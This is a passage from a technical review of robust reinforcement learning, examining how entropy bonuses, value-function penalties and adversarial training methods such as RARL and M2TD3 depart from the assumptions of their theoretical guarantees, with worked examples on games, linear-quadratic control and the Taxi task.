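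The covered set does not always include even the nominal kernel. Eysenbach and Levine argue that the set is not trivial because the budget is at least $T$ times the policy's average entropy. For the ten-step policy with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, their formula gives a budget of 3.3, but including the nominal kernel requires 6.9. The set is therefore empty, since the nominal kernel is the only possible kernel here.

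### Reading a number off for a trained network

An engineer would need four quantities to calculate the bound for a trained network. Test runs give the average logarithm of the reward, and the actor's outputs give the policy's entropy. Calculating the entropy of the next state requires a model of the simulator's noise. The budget is the hardest to calculate because it requires comparing the nominal kernel with each disturbance of interest over all actions and next states.

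In a deterministic simulator, no finite budget covers a kernel that leads to a different next state, and no χ² or KL set covers one either. Noise doesn't fully solve this. In a worked example with Gaussian noise, Eysenbach and Levine point out that the budget needed to cover a disturbance is infinite unless the disturbance increases the variance. A heavier load that shifts the robot arm's movements but leaves the noise unchanged would therefore be outside the set.

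The paper's example has actions between −10 and 10 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, which nature raises to 1.41 while shifting the next state by $b$. Each step then uses a budget of $b^2/2$ plus about 4.6. (The paper prints 5.6 instead of 4.6, which would make the bound even weaker.) The most random policy has an entropy of 3.0 and the noise contributes 1.4, for a total of 4.4, which is less than the budget used. Even with no shift, the bound for a 100-step episode is therefore at most four billionths of the nominal return, whatever the policy.

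Applied papers sometimes cite the theorem as if it covered trained networks. *Single Agent Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bus Fleet Control* (2025) relies on it to call the SAC objective a "provably grounded surrogate" for robust control, and describes the bound as tight. The paper also explains that SAC's policy becomes more deterministic during training. As that happens, the corrected bound stops giving a useful guarantee.

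### Experiments with entropy bonuses

In practice, entropy bonuses have helped much more than these bounds suggest. Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated arm to push a puck to a goal, then put three blocks, each 3 cm wide, across the usual route. SAC with an entropy coefficient of 0.01 often steered around the blocks, but with a coefficient of 0.00001 it almost always hit them. When they instead moved the puck after 20 steps, only the policy with the largest coefficient coped with big displacements.

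In a harder test, the arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and an evolutionary search looked for the worst hole position. When the hole shifted only slightly, SAC and standard training both succeeded nearly every time. With shifts of 1.5 and 2 cm, only SAC did, and with larger shifts neither did. On tasks with changed masses, SAC with a large coefficient at least matched two methods that train an adversary, in five runs of 30 test episodes each.

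These results are good evidence that varied behaviour helps when something blocks the usual route, but they don't confirm the theorem about dynamics. The pushing task has negative rewards, so $\log r$ is undefined, and its simulator is deterministic.

The evidence on rewards is closer to the theory, but one of the two tests is nearly circular. In that test, SAC did well on four standard control tasks under the worst-case reward $r-\log\pi(a|s)$. The average of that reward is the return plus the entropy, which SAC trains for, apart from the entropy coefficient. The other test used ten problems, each with five actions and five possible reward functions. A program chose a training reward whose robust set contained all five functions, then found the maximum-entropy policy for it. On average, this policy achieved 91% of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 60% for choosing at random.

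Ashlag and colleagues compared this bonus with one for state entropy, which rewards a policy for spreading its visits over many states. They used the largest coefficients that lowered nominal performance by less than 5%, and tested each policy for 200 episodes in each of 25 runs. When a large wall was added to an 8-by-8 grid that agents had learned to cross while it was empty, those trained with both bonuses did clearly better than those trained with policy entropy alone or with no bonus. A version of the pushing task gave the same result. With small obstacles scattered over the grid, both kinds of entropy training helped, policy entropy slightly more.

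The advantage of state entropy depended on how many episodes the program used to estimate it. With only four episodes, state entropy was no longer clearly better than policy entropy, though nominal performance hardly changed. Testing only in the training environment would therefore not reveal the loss of robustness.

Two other papers from 2025 report mixed effects. In *Viability of Future Actions*, entropy bonuses combined with penalties for failure kept systems safe under stronger action noise than in training. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* added noise to the observations of two chaotic systems. Raising the entropy coefficient made both more robust up to a point, but raising it further made one more robust and the other less.

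Ashlag and colleagues prove that an entropy bonus can also do harm. For any coefficient and any chosen amount, there is a problem in which the bonus lowers the average return of the worst episodes by that amount. In their construction, one action gives a guaranteed return, and another has almost the same average return but risks a huge loss. The bonus makes the policy choose the two actions about equally often.

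### A norm ball becomes a penalty on the value function

Ashlag and colleagues prove that no regulariser that depends only on the policy and the nominal kernel can exactly reproduce the effect of uncertain dynamics. If every state and action has the same reward, the return is the same under every kernel, so the correct regulariser is zero. A regulariser that ignores the reward would then have to be zero in every other problem too, including those where the return depends on the kernel.

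One solution is to keep the entropy bonus and restore the inner minimum. Mai and Jaillet (2021) do this in *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes* because entropy-regularised policies are themselves sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities. They prove that the resulting update is still a contraction with factor $\gamma$ for rectangular sets, but the program must again find a worst kernel at every update.

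Derman and colleagues remove the minimum by making the penalty depend on the value function. Let $p$ be the nominal next-state distribution for one state and action, and let nature add any change $\Delta$ whose Euclidean norm is at most $\beta$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\min_{\|\Delta\|\le\beta}\ \sum_{s'}\left(p(s')+\Delta(s')\right)v(s')=\sum_{s'}p(s')v(s')-\beta\,\|v\|,$$

and nature attains the minimum with $\Delta=-\beta v/\|v\|$. The robust update is therefore the ordinary update minus $\gamma\beta\|v\|$. If one ball covers all the actions in a state together, the penalty becomes $\gamma\beta\|v\|\|\pi_s\|$, where $\pi_s$ is the list of action probabilities in that state. A ball of radius $\rho$ around the rewards adds $\rho\|\pi_s\|$. Problems with both terms are called twice regularised because the penalty depends on the policy and on the values. The equality holds for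 every policy, and other norms give similar formulas.

The penalty is exact for the ball as defined, but the ball contains changes that don't sum to zero, so some of its members are not probability distributions. If all 25 states of a problem have the value 10, no real change of dynamics can affect the value, yet the penalty is $50\gamma\beta$. Requiring the changes to sum to zero replaces $\|v\|$ by $\|v-\bar v\|$, where $\bar v$ is the average value over all states, which removes the penalty in this example. Some members may still have negative probabilities. Either penalty can therefore be too large but never too small, and the resulting value is still a lower bound for the real kernels in the ball.

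The extra members also weaken the convergence proof, because the proof for ordinary robust updates relies on probabilities that sum to 1. With $S$ states, the contraction factor rises from $\gamma$ to as much as $\gamma(1+\beta\sqrt S)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 25 states, this bound stays below 1 only if $\beta$ is below about 0.002, which allows a shift of about 0.14 percentage points of probability from one state to another. In a deterministic simulator, replacing one next state with another changes the transition probabilities by a vector of norm 1.41. For the arm, a load of 3 kg instead of 2 kg would therefore be far outside the ball.

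The proof of an optimal policy also needs a guarantee that raising the values never lowers the result of an update. A further condition ensures this by limiting $\beta$ to at most the smallest transition probability. No positive radius meets this condition if some transition is impossible, as in an ordinary grid world where the agent can reach only neighbouring cells.

Derman and colleagues timed their method on a 5-by-5 grid with goals worth 1 and 10, averaging over five runs. "Full planning" in the table means modified policy iteration, here with one evaluation step between policy improvements.

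| | Ordinary | Penalty | Numerical inner minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating one policy | 0.008 s | 0.02 s | 54.8 s |
| Full planning | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 118.6 s |

Evaluating the policy with the penalty gave the same values as computing the minimum numerically, as the theorem predicts. This strongly supports using the penalty when the norm ball is the right uncertainty set, but the experiment did not measure returns under changed dynamics.

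*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) adds a Q-learning method with a convergence proof and a deep version based on double DQN. They report that it also works in continuous environments. The deep version has no table of values, so it has to estimate $\|v\|$ from the critic. If the critic's values are too close to zero in states missing from the data, the penalty is too small and the policy gets less protection than the radius implies.

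A trained critic could still provide a policy-level guarantee. Suppose its value in every state is at most the expected nominal target under the policy, minus the exact penalty. Applying the robust update repeatedly to the critic's values then never lowers them, so they are lower bounds on the policy's robust values over the ball. If the condition fails by up to $\delta$ in some states, the lower bound drops by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The training loss cannot confirm the condition, for the same reason it cannot bound the approximation error in Mandal and colleagues' theorem.

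## How deep robust algorithms depart from the assumptions of the proofs

Regularised training avoids the search for a worst-case kernel, but many other deep robust methods run some version of that search while training the policy. Papers about these methods often use the language of the theorems. For example, Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, write that they optimise worst-case performance "to guarantee the performance in the corresponding real-world environment". They train simulated robots whose masses and friction coefficients can lie anywhere in given ranges.

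That sentence is correct on one reading. If a policy has the highest possible worst-case expected return over the ranges, its expected return on the real robot will be at least that high, provided the robot's parameters lie within the ranges and stay fixed during each episode. Tanabe and colleagues state both conditions. But this guarantee applies to an optimal solution of the objective, and the paper has no theorem about the networks that its algorithm, M2TD3, returns. In the conference checklist, they answered "N/A" to the questions about theoretical assumptions and proofs.

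*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) explains in an appendix that the ordinary Bellman operator is a contraction with one fixed point, and describes this guarantee as "justifying the use of neural networks to approximate this fixed point". The theorem shows that there is a single fixed point to approximate, but not that training will come close to it. In the earlier example with two states and one feature, the errors grew in every round even though the operator was a contraction.

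Rao and colleagues also need more than that theorem to prove that their own method converges. The method estimates how far the current policy will stay from failure, multiplies this safety value by a factor $K$ and uses the result to cap its estimate of the task return. The update for either estimate is a contraction if the policy and the other estimate are fixed. But the policy depends on the estimated return, and a tiny change in that estimate can switch the best action and abruptly change the safety values. Rao and colleagues therefore prove convergence differently, for values stored in tables. Their proof requires, among other conditions, that the step size for the return become negligible compared with the step size for the safety values.

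In their deep version, Rao and colleagues always set the learning rate for the return to half the learning rate for the safety values. The proof of optimality also requires $K$ to be at least $101R_{\max}/\delta$ at a discount factor of 0.99, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\delta$ is the smallest safety value of any policy that the proof counts as safe. For a simulated hopping robot, they used $K=800$, which meets the condition only if $\delta$ is at least 0.126 times the largest reward. They chose $K$ by trial, taking the largest value that caused no safety violations or instability. They acknowledge that neural approximation breaks the strict safety guarantee.

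### Alternating training in RARL

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced RARL, the best-known adversarial method. RARL trains two policy networks, an agent and an adversary, in one simulator. The agent controls the robot, and the adversary applies forces to it, for example to the foot of a one-legged hopper. At each step, both networks receive the state and choose an action. The agent then receives the reward, and the adversary receives its negative.

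The training alternates between two phases:

1. The program holds the adversary fixed, runs the two policies together and improves the agent for a set number of updates.
2. It then holds the agent fixed, collects new runs and improves the adversary for a set number of updates.

Both phases use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much a policy can change in one update. The paper describes the cycle as repeating "until convergence". The experiments ran 100 cycles for a pendulum and 500 for each of the other robots.

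An exact solution would be an equilibrium, in which neither policy can do better against the other. Pinto and colleagues avoid solving for one in every cycle because the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of actions. In RARL, the agent therefore learns to resist one particular adversary, which then changes. Tanabe and colleagues point out that alternating between the two policies may never converge, even if each phase finds the exact best response.

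The last phase trains the adversary against the final agent, which is not trained further. Apart from sampling error, the agent's return against this adversary is an upper bound on its robust value over the allowed forces, because a better adversary might lower the return further.

RARL satisfies one assumption of the theory. Its adversary can push differently in each state, so the set of kernels it can produce is s-rectangular if the adversary may use any rule for choosing its forces. But the experiments also tested the policies with changed masses and friction, and a guarantee over forces covers those changes only if the allowed forces can reproduce their effects. Pinto and colleagues hypothesize that forces can do this, and give the example of high friction, which acts like an extra force against the direction of motion.

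An extra kilogram of load on the robot arm weighs about 9.8 newtons. An adversary limited to 5 newtons can't imitate that load, while one limited to 20 newtons can, but it can also push the arm in ways that no load would. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the agent from doing its task.

Tanabe and colleagues use the name "RARL" for a different setup in their main comparison. Their adversary picks one constant set of physical parameters instead of a force for each state, so their RARL results concern a different uncertainty set.

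### M2TD3 step by step

M2TD3 builds on TD3, a standard actor-critic method for continuous actions that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in its targets. For the arm, the only unknown parameter would be the load, between 1 and 3 kg. The program keeps an actor, two critics and five candidates for the worst load, and it works as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, the program chooses a load. For the first 100,000 steps it draws loads uniformly from the whole range. After that it usually draws near one of the candidates, favouring those that have recently been the worst.
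2. The actor moves the arm, with some noise added for exploration. The program stores each transition together with the load.
3. At every step, the program draws 100 stored transitions and updates the critics. Each critic takes the state, the action and the load as inputs. The target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state with nearly the same load.
4. At every second step, the program uses a critic to value the actor's actions in the 100 sampled states. It averages these values separately for each candidate load and treats the candidate with the lowest average as the worst.
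5. It then takes two gradient steps at once. One changes the actor to raise this lowest average, and the other changes the worst candidate to lower it. The other four candidates stay where they are.
6. The program redraws a candidate at random if it comes within 0.1 of another, or if it has recently been the worst no more than 5% of the time.

With one unknown parameter, training ends after 2 million steps. With two it ends after 4 million and with three after 5 million.

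Making the load an input lets the critic estimate a separate return for each load. A robust Bellman update would instead look for a new worst load in every state. Tanabe and colleagues chose their design because they assume static uncertainty, citing mass-produced robot arms that differ slightly from one another but don't change during an episode. M3DDPG, an earlier adversarial method, lets the load change at the next step, which makes its values more pessimistic than this problem requires.

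In *RRLS*, a set of benchmark tasks for robust reinforcement learning, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) say instead that M2TD3 solves the time-varying problem, using an adversary that picks the parameters according to the state. That description fits an extension in Tanabe and colleagues' appendix, which replaces the candidates with an adversary network. The main algorithm uses the same load for every state in the batch, so its objective is closer to the static problem.

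### Action noise and domain randomisation

Other adversaries disturb the agent's actions. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) studies two versions. In one, the adversary's action sometimes replaces the agent's, and in the other the robot carries out a weighted average of the two. A single number $\alpha$, the adversary's share of control, defines the uncertainty set, so the user doesn't need to list masses or friction coefficients.

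The paper acknowledges that this convenience also limits the method, which can't handle every kind of worst-case disturbance. Suppose a joint of the arm can produce torques from −10 to 10 newton-metres and the adversary's share is 10%. With a weighted average, the adversary can change the torque by at most 2 newton-metres. Holding an extra kilogram half a metre from the joint takes 4.9 newton-metres, so the uncertainty set doesn't include that load. The paper derives a policy iteration method for the first version and then builds a deep algorithm from it. The deep algorithm's results "occasionally contradict" the theory.

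Domain randomisation has no adversary and trains a policy to maximise its average return, so theorems about the worst case don't apply to its objective. A policy's average return is never below its robust value and can be far above it.

In Tanabe and colleagues' version, the critic doesn't receive the parameters as an input, so it may not even estimate the average return correctly. Suppose the arm drops half of the loads at the first step, which ends the episode with no reward, and holds the other half for 1,000 steps, earning a point at each. With a discount factor of 0.9, the average return from the start is 5. But 1,000 of every 1,001 stored transitions are successful holds, so a critic that can't distinguish the loads would learn a value of about 9.9.

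### Which assumptions fail, and in which direction

The table lists the main departures from the proofs. The last column shows how each one affects the estimate of a policy's robust value.

| Departure | What the proofs assume | Error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One physical parameter affects many states | A rectangular uncertainty set | Too low if the program lets the parameter vary by state |
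| Gradient search for the worst parameters | An exact inner minimum | Too high |
| Values from a critic network | Exact values or a known error bound | Either direction |
| States gathered under other parameters | Values that are right in every state | Either direction |
| A fixed number of training steps | Updates until the error is below a bound | Either direction |
| Choice of the best-scoring run or checkpoint | A policy chosen without looking at its test score | Too high |

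The uncertainty sets in Zouitine and colleagues' benchmark are ranges of masses and friction coefficients, which they describe as non-rectangular. They warn that methods based on robust value iteration may therefore not return the policy with the best worst case over fixed parameters. Treating such a set as rectangular enlarges it, so the resulting value is cautious.

M2TD3 avoids this enlargement by holding the load fixed, but then the theorems about the robust Bellman operator no longer apply. The Bellman operator for a fixed policy and a given load is still a contraction, but repeated Bellman updates don't find the policy with the best worst-case return over all loads. M2TD3's actor also has no memory, so it can't use the arm's first movements to work out the load, as the best policy for a fixed load might.

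**The search for the worst case.** Suppose a controller's return is 72 with a load of 1 kg, rises to 90 at 1.8 kg, and then falls to 40 at 3 kg. A gradient search that starts below 1.8 kg moves down to 1 kg and stops, giving 72 as the worst case when the true worst case is 40. As in the earlier example with actions A and B, an incomplete search can only overestimate the worst-case return, provided the returns are correct. The actor then keeps training at 1 kg and learns nothing from its failure at 3 kg.

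Using several candidates makes such a miss less likely. A load drawn uniformly between 1 and 3 kg has a 40% chance of starting below 1.8 kg, but five independent draws have only a 1% chance of all starting there. With more parameters, the dangerous region may be harder to find. If it takes up 5% of the uncertainty set, five draws all miss it 77% of the time. M2TD3 keeps redrawing candidates, which gives it more chances to find the region.

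Tanabe and colleagues compared five candidates with one on a pendulum whose pole had an unknown mass. The lowest average return over the tested masses was 822 with five candidates and 577 with one, out of a possible 1,000. Each figure is a mean over ten training runs, with standard errors of 113 and 129. The difference is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so this is weak evidence that the extra candidates helped.

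Redrawing can also discard a candidate that later becomes the worst case again. A candidate that stops being the worst drops from a 20% share to 5% in about 1,400 actor updates, which take less than three episodes of 1,000 steps. The program then replaces it, even though the actor may later get worse at that load. In a running task with unknown friction, the worst tested value shifted between 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0 during training. The candidates in use also shifted, from near 0.1 and 4.0 early on to near 0.5 midway through training. Tanabe and colleagues take this as a sign that the algorithm can follow a changing worst case.

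**The critic.** M2TD3 ranks the candidates by the critic's estimates instead of their true returns. Taking the lowest estimate tends to select a candidate that the critic undervalues. If the true value is 70 for all five loads and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 5, the lowest estimate averages about 64. The actor has the opposite effect, because it learns to choose actions that the critic overvalues. The resulting estimate can therefore be too high or too low.

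The critic's training adds another error. To make the critic's estimates vary smoothly, M2TD3 shifts the load in each target by a random amount, up to a quarter of the range, or half a kilogram for the arm. If the controller fails only in a narrow band of loads, the targets for that band include values from loads just outside it, where the controller does better. Averaging over loads within the range can only raise the lowest value, so the critic may underestimate how serious a narrow failure is.

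Tanabe and colleagues acknowledge that M2TD3 may not select the true worst case, because the search may be incomplete, the critic may need more training, or the critic's values may differ from the actual returns.

Even with a perfect critic, M2TD3 can misidentify the worst load, because it compares loads by averaging the critic's values over stored states, which it gathered with many different loads. Suppose a 3 kg load makes the arm sag for 60% of an episode, but only 10% of the stored states show a sagging arm. With that load, the value is 20 when the arm sags and 80 otherwise. The average is 74 over the stored states, but 44 over the states the arm would visit with that load. If a 1 kg load has a value of 70 in every state, M2TD3 wrongly treats 1 kg as the worst load.

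In this example the error hides the worst case, but it could also make a load look worse than it is. Gathering all the data near the current worst load would reduce the mismatch but leave the critic with little data about other loads, and the program needs value estimates for those loads to detect when the worst load changes. As a compromise, M2TD3 samples widely at first and narrows the spread around the candidates to a tenth of its initial setting by the middle of training.

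Robust value iteration can stop once its error is provably small, but deep methods usually stop after a fixed number of steps. Zouitine and colleagues collected their results after 5 million steps "to ensure a fair comparison after convergence", but they report that in one task RARL stabilised only towards the end of training.

A flat learning curve wouldn't provide an error bound either. In the two-state example, with frozen targets and clipping, the values settled far from the true ones. More training might improve a deep method's policy or make it worse, and the number of steps doesn't show which.

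An engineer who saves the network at intervals, keeps the checkpoint with the best test score and reports that score will probably overstate the policy's performance. Suppose 50 checkpoints all have a true worst-case return of 70, and their test scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5. The best score will average about 81. Choosing by score is useful if some checkpoints really are better, but the engineer should test the chosen one again in new episodes before reporting a result.

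Tanabe and colleagues avoid this problem by evaluating the final policy of every run. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task and report the average reward of the best one in a table. Their graphs also show the mean and percentiles over all 50, which better indicate what a single run is likely to produce.

The choice of test settings raises the same issue. Rao and colleagues chose the strength of their disturbances partly because stronger ones caused many safety violations with every method. They also used five random seeds on which earlier algorithms had reportedly been stable. Their low violation rates therefore apply to disturbances they already knew some methods could handle.

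### Why researchers still use the theory

The theorems are still relevant to deep methods despite these departures, because they define what a solution would be and help researchers decide which problem to solve. Tanabe and colleagues used the distinction between static and time-varying uncertainty, which they take from Nilim and El Ghaoui, to decide what their critic should estimate. They also note that the max-min problem is generally intractable when a deep network supplies the values. In practice, researchers usually have to choose among approximate methods, because no exact one is available for robots of this size.

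Researchers often state the limits themselves. Tanabe and colleagues explain that their training objective would differ from the true one even with a perfect critic. They report that domain randomisation had better worst-case performance than their method when the parameter ranges were small, and suggest that their optimisation may have returned suboptimal policies. Zouitine and colleagues warn that gradient-based adversarial training can stop at a point that doesn't solve the max-min problem. They mention two attempts to prevent this, randomising over policies and training a population of adversaries.

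This is a good defence of the methods and answers much of the criticism of the papers when they are read in full, but it does less to justify the word "guarantee" in an abstract, where readers may see it without the conditions. Tanabe and colleagues could have written that M2TD3 trains a policy against an estimate of the worst case over given parameter ranges. That would be accurate and still explain why someone might use the algorithm.

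## Experiments on problems whose robust solution is known

Nobody knows the best possible worst-case return for a simulated walking robot, so a low score could be due to the algorithm, the network or the difficulty of the task. In some small problems the robust solution can be calculated exactly, so researchers can test the algorithm on its own. Adversarial training fails on some of these problems even without neural networks or sampling noise.

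### A game with one number for each player

Tanabe and colleagues give an example in which the agent chooses a number $x$ to raise the payoff and the adversary chooses a number $y$ to lower it:

$$f(x,y)=y^2-x^2+\alpha xy.$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly each player's choice affects the other's. If the agent picks $x=0$, the payoff can't fall below 0, and if the adversary picks $y=0$, it can't rise above 0. The robust solution is therefore $x=0$, and the point (0, 0) is a saddle point, where neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. The payoff is concave in $x$ and convex in $y$, which makes this one of the easiest kinds of max-min problem.

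RARL trains the agent and the adversary in turns. If each turn finds the exact best response, the agent moves to $x=\alpha y/2$ and the adversary then moves to $y=-\alpha x/2$. A full round multiplies $y$ by $-\alpha^2/4$, so the players approach the saddle point if $\alpha$ is below 2 and move away from it if $\alpha$ is above 2. The table shows two rounds with $\alpha=3$, starting from $y=1$.

| Turn | $x$ | $y$ | Payoff |
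|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1.5 | 1 | 3.25 |
| Adversary | 1.5 | −2.25 | −7.31 |
| Agent | −3.375 | −2.25 | 16.45 |
| Adversary | −3.375 | 5.06 | −37.02 |

The agent's score against the current adversary, measured at the end of the agent's own turn, rises from 3.25 to 16.45, while its worst-case score falls from −7.31 to −37.02. An engineer who looked only at the first score would think that training was going well.

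The trouble arises because each player responds in full to an opponent who is about to move. If both players moved only halfway toward their best responses, the error with $\alpha=3$ would shrink by about half per round, although with $\alpha$ above 6 even half steps would diverge. Keeping old opponents also helps. IWOCS, the incremental method of Zouitine and colleagues, keeps a list of worst cases and would choose 1.5, 0.42 and −0.13 in its first three rounds.

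Stopping each turn early is therefore a natural remedy for RARL, but Tanabe and colleagues doubt that it is enough. The critic of RARL's agent doesn't take the uncertain parameter as an input, so its estimates become out of date whenever the adversary changes that parameter.

M2TD3 instead updates both players at once with small gradient steps. In this game with $\alpha=3$, a step size of 0.1 brings the players about 15% closer to the saddle point at each step, and they converge to it for any step size below 0.31. *Convergence of two-timescale gradient descent ascent dynamics* (2025) analyses such methods for quadratic games in which one player learns much faster than the other.

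Without the squared terms, the payoff would be $\alpha xy$, and even simultaneous steps would move the players further from the saddle point every time, however small the steps. Tanabe and colleagues also note that simultaneous steps can fail when the max-min solution is not a saddle point, which is one reason M2TD3 keeps several candidates for the worst case.

Alternation does not always fail. *Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Gaussian Regulator with Stationary Distributions* (2024) studies a control problem with an uncertain noise distribution, where a form of alternating updates amounts to the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard optimisation algorithm.

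### Linear dynamics with a quadratic cost

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found similar failures in one of the basic models of control theory. In its one-dimensional form, a number $x_t$ measures how far a system is from its target, and

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Cw_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the agent's control and $w_t$ is the adversary's disturbance, which stands for anything the model leaves out. The cost of a step is $Qx_t^2+R_uu_t^2-R_ww_t^2$. The agent tries to make the total cost low and the adversary tries to make it high. There is no limit on the disturbance, but the last term charges the adversary for it.

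Under standard conditions, the game has an equilibrium in which both players use linear rules, $u_t=-Kx_t$ and $w_t=-Lx_t$. Each policy is then determined by a single number, its gain. The next state is the current one times $A-BK-CL$, and the system is stable if this multiplier is between −1 and 1.

In the example, $A=2.7$, $B=-0.45$, $C=-0.15$, $Q=1$, $R_u=1$ and $R_w=2.0736$. The multiplier is therefore $2.7+0.45K+0.15L$. Without control, any deviation would grow 2.7-fold at every step. The equilibrium gains are $K=-5.50$ for the agent and $L=0.88$ for the adversary.

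An agent gain of −4.6 seems a reasonable starting point because it gives a multiplier of 0.63 without disturbance. The table shows the total cost for a system that starts at $x_0=1$ if the agent keeps this gain while the adversary improves.

| Adversary's gain | Multiplier | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 36.7 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 51.3 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 103 |
| 2.4 | 0.99 | 513 |

The multiplier reaches 1 at an adversary gain of about 2.47, and the cost grows without limit as the gain approaches that value. The adversary therefore has no best response, and each improvement brings the system closer to instability. Zhang and colleagues used exact gradients and a step size of $10^{-10}$, but the adversary still drove the system into the unstable region, where the cost is not well defined and training can't continue.

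### Failure from a safer starting point

The obvious remedy is to start from a gain that keeps the system stable under the worst disturbance. Zhang and colleagues call such a gain robustly stabilising. In the example, gains between about −8.22 and −3.78 stabilise the undisturbed system, but only those between about −6.66 and −4.95 are robustly stabilising.

Starting from −6.6, the adversary does have a best response, a gain of −2.56, which it found within 100 updates. The adversary's gain then stays fixed while the agent improves. The table shows how the agent's cost changes, again with $x_0=1$.

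| Agent's gain | Multiplier with the adversary | Multiplier without it | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6.6 | −0.65 | −0.27 | 54.1 |
| −5 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 12.5 |
| −4 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 4.6 |
| −3.5 | 0.74 | 1.13 | −0.8 |
| −3 | 0.97 | 1.35 | −53.7 |

The cost falls throughout, but by the time the gain reaches −3.5, the controller can no longer stabilise the system on its own. It relies on the adversary's disturbance, which at this stage happens to push the state back towards the target. The cost becomes negative because it subtracts a penalty for the adversary's disturbance, so the agent benefits from keeping the state large enough for the adversary to keep incurring that penalty. Again, there is no best response, since the cost falls without limit as the multiplier approaches 1. Zhang and colleagues again found that even tiny steps led to instability if the agent took enough of them.

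These failures come from the order and length of the updates. The game has a well-defined solution at −5.50, and both starting gains are within 1.2 of it.

### An update that provably converges

Zhang and colleagues prove convergence for a different schedule, a double loop. In the inner loop, the adversary finds its exact best response to the agent's current gain. In the outer loop, the agent takes one small step against that response. The adversary then starts again, so the agent cannot exploit an outdated adversary.

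Each step is a natural policy gradient step, which is a gradient step rescaled to account for how often the system visits each state. If the first gain is robustly stabilising and the agent's step size is below a stated limit, every later gain is robustly stabilising too. The gains then converge to the equilibrium, with an error of order $1/N$ after $N$ outer steps. If the inner loop's step size is small enough, it converges geometrically from any stabilising adversary gain, including zero.

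When the agent's gain starts at −6.6, the theorem allows a step size of at most about 0.018. With that step size, the gain moves to −5.78, −5.66 and −5.59 in the first three outer steps and continues toward −5.50. Long alternating turns made the system unstable from this same starting point.

The theorem assumes exact gradients and an exact inner solution. In simulations, Zhang and colleagues found that schedules requiring much less computation often worked as well, such as one step for each player in turn or simultaneous steps, provided that the starting gain was robustly stabilising. But some schedules with several adversary steps per agent step failed even from such a start, and Zhang and colleagues write that the exact starting conditions for the less computationally demanding schedules remain unclear.

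*Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains why a method needs special care to stay in the robustly stabilising range. In ordinary linear-quadratic control, the cost goes to infinity as a controller approaches instability, so a method that keeps lowering the cost stays away from the edge. With an adversary, the worst-case cost can stay finite right up to the edge. In the example, it is about 34 at the equilibrium gain and only about 46 at a gain of −4.95, but infinite just beyond. The follow-up proves that, for problems with a fixed number of steps, a double-loop method can work from a finite number of sampled trajectories without knowing the dynamics.

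Two papers extend these results. *An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (2026) estimates unknown dynamics by regression and chooses from a confidence set a model for which the game is solvable. Its regret bound assumes that the data keep exciting every part of the dynamics. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) bounds the regret of a double-loop method when the objective is smooth in both players' parameters. The number of adversary steps per round grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy.

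### How to check a given gain

Whether a gain is robustly stabilising can be checked without knowing how anyone found it. Write $m=A-BK$ for the multiplier without a disturbance, and look for a positive number $v$ such that

$$Qx^2+R_u(Kx)^2-R_ww^2+v\,(mx+Cw)^2<v\,x^2$$

for every state $x$ and disturbance $w$, except when both are zero. The inequality means that the cost of one step, plus $v$ times the square of the next state, is always less than $v$ times the square of the current state. Adding this up over all steps shows that the total cost is at most $v\,x_0^2$, whatever the disturbances are. They don't have to follow a linear rule.

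For a gain of −6.6, every $v$ between about 54.1 and 75.9 works. For example, taking $v=60$ proves that the total cost is at most $60x_0^2$. For a gain of −4.6, no $v$ works. In systems with many state variables, $v$ becomes a matrix, and finding it means solving a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem for which good solvers exist.

This is a policy-level guarantee. It requires the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$, and it covers linear controllers on linear dynamics.

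An equivalent test uses the $H_\infty$ norm, which measures how strongly the worst disturbance affects the weighted state and control. A gain is robustly stabilising if this norm is below 1. The norm is about 1.33 for a gain of −4.6 and 0.95 for a gain of −6.6. Zhang, Hu and Başar also used the norm to repair bad starting gains. They began at −4.6, took small steps that lowered the norm until it was below 1, and then switched to adversarial training, which converged. They have not yet proved that the repair always works.

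Without the matrices, a program can estimate the norm from simulated trajectories, but this is weaker evidence. In *Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Keivan, Havens and colleagues (2021) use the double loop to design robust controllers from a simulator alone, and note that their estimate is typically a lower bound on the norm. A controller with an estimated norm of 0.98 could therefore have a true norm of 1.05 and fail the test.

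### Robust Q-learning and RARL on the Taxi task

The linear-quadratic examples have continuous states. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, Wang and Zou compared RARL with a robust method on the Taxi task, whose states are few enough to list in a table. A taxi on a small grid has to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination.

Their uncertainty set lets nature take over with probability $R$. At each step, the next state comes from the nominal kernel with probability $1-R$, and nature may choose it freely otherwise. Nature's best choice is always the state with the lowest value. In terms of rewards, robust Q-learning therefore moves the stored value of a state and action towards

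$$r+\gamma(1-R)\,V(s')+\gamma R\,\min_{z}V(z),$$

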